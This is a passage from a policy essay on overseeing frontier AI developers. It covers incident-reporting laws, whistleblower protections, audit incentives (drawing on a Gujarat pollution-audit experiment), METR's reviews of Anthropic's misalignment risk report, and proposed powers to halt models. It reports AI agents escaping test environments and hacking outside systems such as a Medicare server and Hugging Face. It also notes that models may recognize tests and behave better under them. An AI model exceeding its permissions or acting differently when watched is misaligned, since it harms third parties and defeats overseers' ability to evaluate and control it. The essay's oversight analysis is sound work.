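Companies object that reporting takes staff time and that the reports could reveal trade secrets or information useful to attackers. The time looks manageable for large developers. If OpenAI had reported all 19 of the cases that Fortune counted to the three states and the EU, and each of the 76 filings had taken 40 hours, the total would have been about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work for one person. The real burden is smaller, because few if any of those cases would qualify under the present state definitions.

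The objection is stronger if legislators widen the definitions, as the Medicare breach suggests they should. A rule that covered every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions could produce thousands of reports a year, and officials would struggle to read them. Limiting the rule to successful access to someone else's system would still cover the Medicare breach but avoid most of those reports. Different deadlines and forms in each state also add work without improving safety. All three states allow a developer to satisfy the incident rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once officials have designated one.

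The laws give secrets strong protection. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff who need to know may see reports about internal use. A thief could still break into the government's files and get a list of ways that AI systems have failed, but an agency can reduce that danger by storing technical details separately and deleting them once the fault is fixed.

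Keeping reports secret prevents outside researchers from learning from them. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics say SB 53's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility. Publishing a technical account of each incident after a delay, as aviation does, would address most of that complaint without helping attackers much. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

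### What whistleblowers can report

If a company leaves something out of its reports, its employees may be the only people who know. A whistleblower law protects them from punishment for telling someone.

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they may report it even if the company has broken no law. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of legal violations. Since failing to report an incident is now a violation, any employee who reasonably believes that the company hid one can tell the authorities.

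If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing even without the disclosure. This heavy burden matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

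Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to any employee who raises a concern and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any director the employee has accused.

LawAI finds several weaknesses. The definition of a covered employee is vague, so a security engineer may not know whether they are covered. It is hard for anyone to estimate in advance whether harm would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The prospect of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but only when the employee can afford to sue.

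The largest gap in protection is for people who are not employees. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes the law for also leaving out outside assessors, who may find a critical problem and be unable to speak up. Confidentiality agreements like the one METR signed with OpenAI make this a practical concern.

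Illinois follows California closely. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but New York's general law partly fills this gap by protecting contractors and people who report a danger to public health or safety.

These limits could have mattered in the Medicare case if an OpenAI engineer in California had wanted in August to warn Services Australia, whose server was vulnerable. The breach probably wasn't a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's silence probably didn't violate SB 53. To claim protection, the engineer would therefore have had to argue that the hack broke some other law. SB 53 also doesn't include foreign agencies among the recipients it lists. On this reading, which no court has tested, emailing the California attorney general would have been much safer than emailing Services Australia.

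## Independent audits and government examiners

Incident reports and whistleblower laws depend on someone inside a company speaking up, while an audit relies on an outsider to examine the company. The White House, several members of Congress and some of the leading AI companies say they want outside checks, but they disagree widely on who should carry them out and who should choose the examiners.

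### What makes a check an audit

An audit is an outsider's check of a company or its product against some standard. Its value depends on the answers to four questions:

- What does the auditor check? It may be a model, the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct, such as whether staff follow the security rules.
- Against what standard? The auditor could use a law, an industry norm or the company's own promises.
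- With what access? Some auditors only read documents, while others also test models, search records and interview staff.
- For whom? An auditor may report to the company's directors, a regulator or the public.

A capability evaluation is narrower than an audit. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network showed what the model could do, but not whether OpenAI protects the model's weights or investigates its agents' behavior.

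In a risk report, a company makes its own case about the dangers of its AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of danger: misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent. An outside auditor needs a risk report, just as a financial auditor needs a company's accounts, but the report is no substitute for an audit.

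Financial auditing has one set of standards for how companies keep their accounts and another for how auditors check them. Standards of the second kind have begun to appear for AI. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, to which METR's staff contributed. But there is no comparable agreement on how safe a developer has to be, so an auditor can follow good procedure and still have no agreed standard to measure the company against.

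It also matters whether the auditor looks at one model or at the whole company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors assessing a company periodically over assessing a single model at its release. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, so an audit timed to the release can come too late. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted the periodic approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and looked at the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

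### When a company picks its own auditor

In most industries, the company that needs an audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. A strict auditor may then lose the client. Let $k$ be the chance that an honest but unwelcome report costs the auditor the client, and $R$ the value of that client's future business. Let $c$ be the chance that someone catches a false report, and $D$ what the auditor then loses in fines, fees and reputation. Honesty is the better business decision when

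$$cD > kR.$$

Legislators who want honest audits often raise $D$ by threatening bad auditors with harsh penalties. This achieves little if nobody checks the auditors' work, because $c$ is then close to zero.

In AI, $R$ could be unusually large because there are so few clients. If six developers divided their audits evenly among three firms, each firm would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left. Such an auditor could keep a client without lying, by accepting a weak explanation or choosing a milder word.

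An auditor that takes no fee can still face the same pressure. METR runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but its research depends on model access and free usage from the companies it assesses. In METR's case, $R$ is mostly access, which a company can withdraw.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether better incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

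Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

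The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever they found.
- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
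- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The comparison was damning. For particulates (soot and dust from boilers), auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. An honest auditor would also find few plants sitting just below the limit, but the old system's auditors reported nearly three quarters of them there:

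| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since auditors still reported too many plants just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

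Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

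The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest, made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomized. The parts also support one another. Without repeat checks, a randomly assigned auditor could take the flat fee and invent the numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors more business, which would work against the repeat checks.

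### How much of this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest carries over most easily, because it doesn't depend on pollution. A license may also not be enough to keep auditors honest. In Gujarat, every auditor under the old system was certified, yet they misreported 29% of the readings.

Measurement carries over much less well from pollution audits to AI audits. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney and get a comparable number. No such instrument can show whether the risk from a model is low, so two AI auditors can sincerely disagree about it. But an AI audit also contains facts that a second team could check by rerunning a test on a saved copy of the model, reading a random sample of agent records, or confirming who had access to the weights on a given day. Suppose an audit relies on 30 such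 facts and 5 of them are wrong. A second team that checks 6 at random will find at least one error about 70% of the time, with a fifth of the work of checking all 30. Auditors should therefore base their conclusions on checkable facts wherever they can, and say which parts are judgment.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. Only a few organizations could audit AI companies. Still, the benefit comes mainly from not letting the company choose its own auditor, and an agency could make that choice from a list of only three organizations.

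Auditors in both systems told Gujarat's plants when they were coming, so a plant could turn on its filters just for that day. An AI company could likewise change its practices temporarily for an announced visit. The model may also behave better if it recognizes a test, and Anthropic says one limit of its risk report is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Gujarat's plants also had good reason to fear a bad report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. The laws on frontier AI are too new for any regulator to have a similar enforcement record.

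### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, is METR's assessment of one part of the August report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. It gave three main reasons: the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, unnoticed severe misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent the worst harm.

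METR's reviewers checked Anthropic's argument rather than its models. They had no outside standard and asked only whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their own work "relatively lightweight". They wrote for the public, but Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

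METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or the safeguards. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

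The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. Of Anthropic's three supporting arguments, METR relied mostly on limited ability. That argument weakens as models improve, so a verdict like this soon goes out of date. METR's access was also narrow, and someone who reads only a company's account can find flaws in the reasoning but can't find the facts that the company omitted.

Two weeks later METR published the results of a much deeper look at a different part of the report, on automated AI research. The table compares the two:

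| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | Risk from automated AI research, and how fast that research is speeding up |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report, extensive private data and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redact | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
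| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, though the models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold |

Readers can follow the whole October argument, but it rests on a single document. The November conclusions rest on far more evidence, much of which readers have to take on trust. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

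Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up its rivals. That concern is serious, especially for anyone who worries about an AI race, but it applies only to publication. An auditor could give a regulator the full version and publish a redacted one, and the regulator could then judge whether the redactions were fair. The regulator would need a right to the full text and somewhere secure to keep it.

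METR's reviews have also led to changes in the documents under review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The process improved Anthropic's argument, but it also raised a slight conflict of interest, because an auditor who helps improve a document has a stake in it when grading it. Publishing both reviews lets outsiders see how much METR's assessment changed.

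Anthropic has since offered better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement the company announced on October 15. Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. This addresses the two main weaknesses of the October review. But a company without a veto can still redact, so the problem with the November assessment could come back.

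### Six arrangements on offer

Everything METR has done at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. Six other arrangements would reach more companies, and some would make the audits compulsory:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor that each company hires | Voluntary; companies hire by December 31 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Law; audits start in 2028 |
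| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organizations | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations, with federal approval before release | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | Leaked draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft; most measures start 18 months after passage |

**The White House accord** is the fastest and the vaguest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September, and that the White House published its timeline on December 3. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a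 meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

None of these dated commitments settles what the auditor may see, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The order of the dates is also odd, since the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards exist, and the company writes those standards. Four weeks is a short time to find a qualified auditor and check it for conflicts of interest. The only audience for the audit with a date attached is a committee of the company's own board. The accord could still be useful if companies hire good auditors early and give them real access, but it leaves those choices to them.

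Of the six, only Illinois's is already law. Its auditors examine each large frontier developer as a company every year, which fits METR's preference for periodic checks. If they measure each developer against the safety framework it wrote for itself, the audit will be only as strict as that framework. If the developer also picks the auditor, Illinois will have recreated Gujarat's old system of annual visits by auditors with a conflict of interest. Yearly audits are also infrequent given how fast AI is improving. If performance on software tasks keeps doubling every 4.2 months, as in the results that AISI cites, it will rise about sevenfold between audits.

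The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both assign audits to "independent verification organizations", according to Hashim and colleagues. FRONTIER sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators but no binding federal safety standards for models, so a licensed evaluator could report that a company's practices were poor but not that they violated a federal standard. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the audit would inform a specific decision and be hard to ignore. However, a rule about release may not cover internal use, which Anthropic's own risk report treats as a likelier source of harm from misaligned models than use by customers.

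Licensing would keep out plainly unqualified organizations. But for both bills, the evidence from Gujarat suggests asking who chooses and pays the organization before asking who licenses it.

Anthropic's draft bill also requires outside evaluators, but unlike under FRONTIER, they would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is close to what happened in Gujarat, where the going rate for audits fell below the cost of doing them. The draft is therefore weaker on standards than any other bill discussed here, and only Congress could change that.

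Self-certification has some merit in the short run, because a licensing office takes time to set up and a strict one might approve so few evaluators that companies would wait months for an audit. That would justify only a temporary exemption from licensing. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 315, so the Illinois audits might never happen. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will revise it.

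The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and, at least on paper, does best on all four questions. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, which gives them access, and would test models against government safety standards before internal as well as external deployment. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says in the statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that the Act "brings in an outside set of eyes". The results would go to an agency that can act on them, and the company would neither choose nor pay the evaluators.

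It is also the slowest of the federal proposals to take effect. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, most of it would start in the fall of 2028.

### Too few qualified auditors

By a rough count, giving each of the accord's six signers a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people. METR's November assessment took a small team 11 weeks and covered one type of risk at one company. At that pace, covering three types of risk at six companies once a year would take 198 team-weeks, or about four teams working every week of the year. This is not many people, but they have to understand how frontier models work, and most people who do can earn far more at the companies they would be auditing.

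Money could help. If 36 auditors cost $500,000 a year each, including salaries and equipment, the total is $18 million a year, or $3 million for each of six companies. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the state laws' $500 million revenue test. An agency could collect this as a levy and pay the auditors itself, as the central pool did in Gujarat, so that the companies don't pay their own auditors directly.

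An ordinary audit firm can do parts of an audit without AI researchers. It can check that a company ran the tests it says it ran, kept the records it promised to keep, and removed a former employee's access to the weights. AI researchers, who are scarce, could then concentrate on questions only they can answer, such as whether a test would have caught a model that was trying to pass it. The risk is that a company could pass the routine part, advertise the result, and let the public assume that someone had checked the rest.

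A shortage of auditors also makes it harder to discipline them. If only three are qualified and one does poor work, an agency that disqualifies it loses a third of its auditing capacity. Auditors know this, so the threat of disqualification is less convincing than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of other firms could have taken over the work.

### Examiners who work inside the company

Resident examiners solve several of these problems. They see how a company behaves on an ordinary day, so it can't prepare for a visit. They also learn its systems once instead of starting again every year. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier company to report incidents, help assess how models are trained and verify that companies keep their safety commitments. Amodei also pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

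Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Under accounting rules, which are much stricter, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

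METR's record partly answers this concern. Within six months it found one of Anthropic's reports inadequately supported, called part of another far from adequate, and said that the company might have missed its own warning line. An evaluator that had stopped caring about the truth would be unlikely to write that. But in October and again in November, METR also agreed with Anthropic's central claim that the risk was low. That claim may well be correct, but an evaluator that was strict about details and lenient about the conclusion would probably have agreed with it too. Outsiders who can't see the redacted evidence can't easily tell whether METR's agreement reflects low risk or leniency.

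Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Government evaluators of the kind described in the SAFE AI draft would not have this weakness, but they might still grow too close to the company. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its bank supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, despite having full legal authority. An examiner who spends two years on site with the engineers will come to like some of them, absorb their view of which risks are realistic, and perhaps hope for a job at the company.

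Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial, even if they try. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed, so closeness doesn't always prevent honest auditing. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, which tests the effect of closeness much less than sharing an office with the client would.

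The usual remedy is to rotate examiners, but each new examiner needs time to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year posting but only an eighth of a two-year posting. With so few qualified people, two years looks like the better compromise, provided the members of a team don't all leave at once. A waiting period before an examiner may join the company would deal with the job offers, and US law already imposes a one-year wait on senior bank examiners. For AI, a waiting period would make recruitment even harder unless the agency paid people enough to accept it.

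Repeat checks may do more than either. A second team that never works in the building, and so has no colleagues there to disappoint, could verify a random sample of the residents' factual findings against the original records. It would need full access for a few weeks at a time.

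## Powers to stop a model, and checks on their use

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can only report it. Stopping the model requires an official with the legal power to do so, and that official may stop the wrong model, act too late, or use the power against a company the government dislikes. As of December 2026, EU law provides such a power. The US government has improvised one from export controls, and members of Congress have proposed several replacements.

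### Fines, licenses, injunctions and emergency orders

Governments have four main ways to hold back a model. They differ in who must act first and who must prove something:

| Power | Who acts first | Who must prove what | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The authority, after a violation | The authority proves the violation | Stays available |
| License before release | The developer applies | The developer shows that the model meets the standard | Stays unreleased |
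| Court injunction | The authority asks a judge | The authority persuades the judge | Stays available until the judge rules |
| Emergency order | The authority orders a halt | The authority justifies the order, often afterwards | Stops at once |

The last column matters most when decisions are slow. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and the case takes 30 days. Under a license requirement or an emergency order, people go those 30 days without a model that is probably harmless, while under a fine or an injunction they are exposed to the 20% chance that it is dangerous. A faster decision reduces both losses, so developers and safety advocates both have reason to want deadlines.

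### The EU's powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

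Under the Act, the Commission can demand measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restricting or recalling a model is much harsher, yet the Act requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. The developer can also sue in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not suspend the measure unless the court orders a suspension.

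The Commission may soon make serious use of these powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a defense. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into another company's server. But this exclusion may not apply, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its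 intended purpose, and nobody planned the escapes as trials.

Whether an exemption for unreleased models applies will also depend on the facts of each case. In July an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agent as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. If a released model carried out part of the hack, the exemption would cover only part of the case.

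A broad exemption would make the law weakest during tests with safeguards off, when models are most dangerous to outsiders, but a very narrow one could discourage companies from running the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. The Commission could avoid most of this conflict by not restricting the tests themselves and enforcing only the duty to contain them.

### Review in the United States

No US statute was written to let an agency stop a dangerous AI model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before release.

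Two events that summer looked much less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Roll Call reports that Commerce lifted the controls later in June.

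OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalized a practice of government approval. It also doubts that OpenAI's consent was voluntary, because the company had just seen what the government did to Anthropic.

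The most capable American models can fairly be described as needing government approval in practice before release. A developer held back a finished model, officials decided when it could be released, and the company had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. These are the main features of a license. However, OpenAI never tested what would happen if it refused, and developers sometimes limit a launch without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Two cases are also too few to show that every release needs permission. Still, in December Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

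However, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company knows what to submit, what standard it has to meet, when to expect an answer and where to appeal, but OpenAI had no such law to rely on.

### Six proposals

Congress and California are considering very different replacements. The table covers only the power to stop a model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Who must act first |
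|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | The department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or an emergency | The developer before release; the Secretary in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Until it approves the model | The developer |
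| California's recommendations | State authority | An emergency | The state |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent risk above a set level of harm | Commerce, by going to court |

Senators were also negotiating their own bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block certain releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government.

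**The FRONTIER Act** has the most detailed procedure. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

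The order can be limited to certain users, uses or ways of reaching the model, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could keep a model from the public but still let banks and hospitals use it to find flaws in their own software.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

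A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The main weakness is that no court can hear a challenge until there is a final order, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore spend 45 days under an order that no judge has examined. The Secretary also picks the officer who runs the hearing. When the case reaches the federal district court in Washington, the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a reasonable mistake would stand.

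Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, or about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a willful violation.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that also carries a strong emergency power. The text provides little between disclosure and that power. An auditor may find a developer's precautions inadequate, but the section on auditors sets no penalty for inadequate precautions alone. The developer has to describe how it will respond to the auditor's advice, and the Secretary can use the emergency power only once the risk is both imminent and catastrophic. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a later revision would add civil penalties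 for near misses, which would partly fill the gap.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, so that their engineers could carry out an order to stop one (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). A company without these means could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so the breadth of the power is not yet known.

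**The SAFE AI Act** would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also create an emergency power to stop a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this power as "targeted" at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without the standards and government evaluators meant to inform that decision.

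The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. This is the strongest protection against a danger that appears just before launch, because a model stays unreleased until someone clears it. It is also the easiest power to abuse quietly, since an official can stop a model by doing nothing. A deadline for decisions would help, but the law would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic release would leave little protection if the regulator is understaffed, but without it the deadline would have little effect.

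**California's recommendations**, published in November, call for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, along with state safety standards, independent testing and verified plans for containing a model. They are not law, though the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. Legislators can't list every emergency in advance, but they could name a few clear cases, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and require more evidence for anything else.

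### Anthropic's draft and the case for going to court first

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to get approval from a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge would need to find a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

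The numbers in Anthropic's draft attracted attention but are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The bills differ much more in who decides. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary issues the order and a judge later reviews whether it was reasonable. Hashim explains that under Anthropic's draft, the judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and nothing stops the model until the judge rules.

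Critics say the draft bill protects developers. The judge must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is today. Safety advocates more widely said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

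The case for court review is that a judge doesn't answer to the president, who may have a quarrel with the company, and hears both sides before anyone loses money. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earned half of it from one model, a mistaken 45-day halt would cost about $3 billion. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies". Even Hashim, who thinks the bill is weak, sees it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted.

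This is a strong argument for involving a judge, but a weaker one for delaying a halt until the judge rules. In urgent cases, a federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. Congress could adapt this procedure by letting an official halt a model immediately, with the order expiring after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. A company would then face two weeks of restriction without review instead of FRONTIER's 45 days, and the public would not have to wait for a ruling before the model was halted.

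A judge with no technical training might reasonably give weight to an expert agency's reading of a test. But the judge should give less weight to the agency's claim that it treated the company fairly, because courts know more about fair treatment than the agency does.

### One model under four regimes

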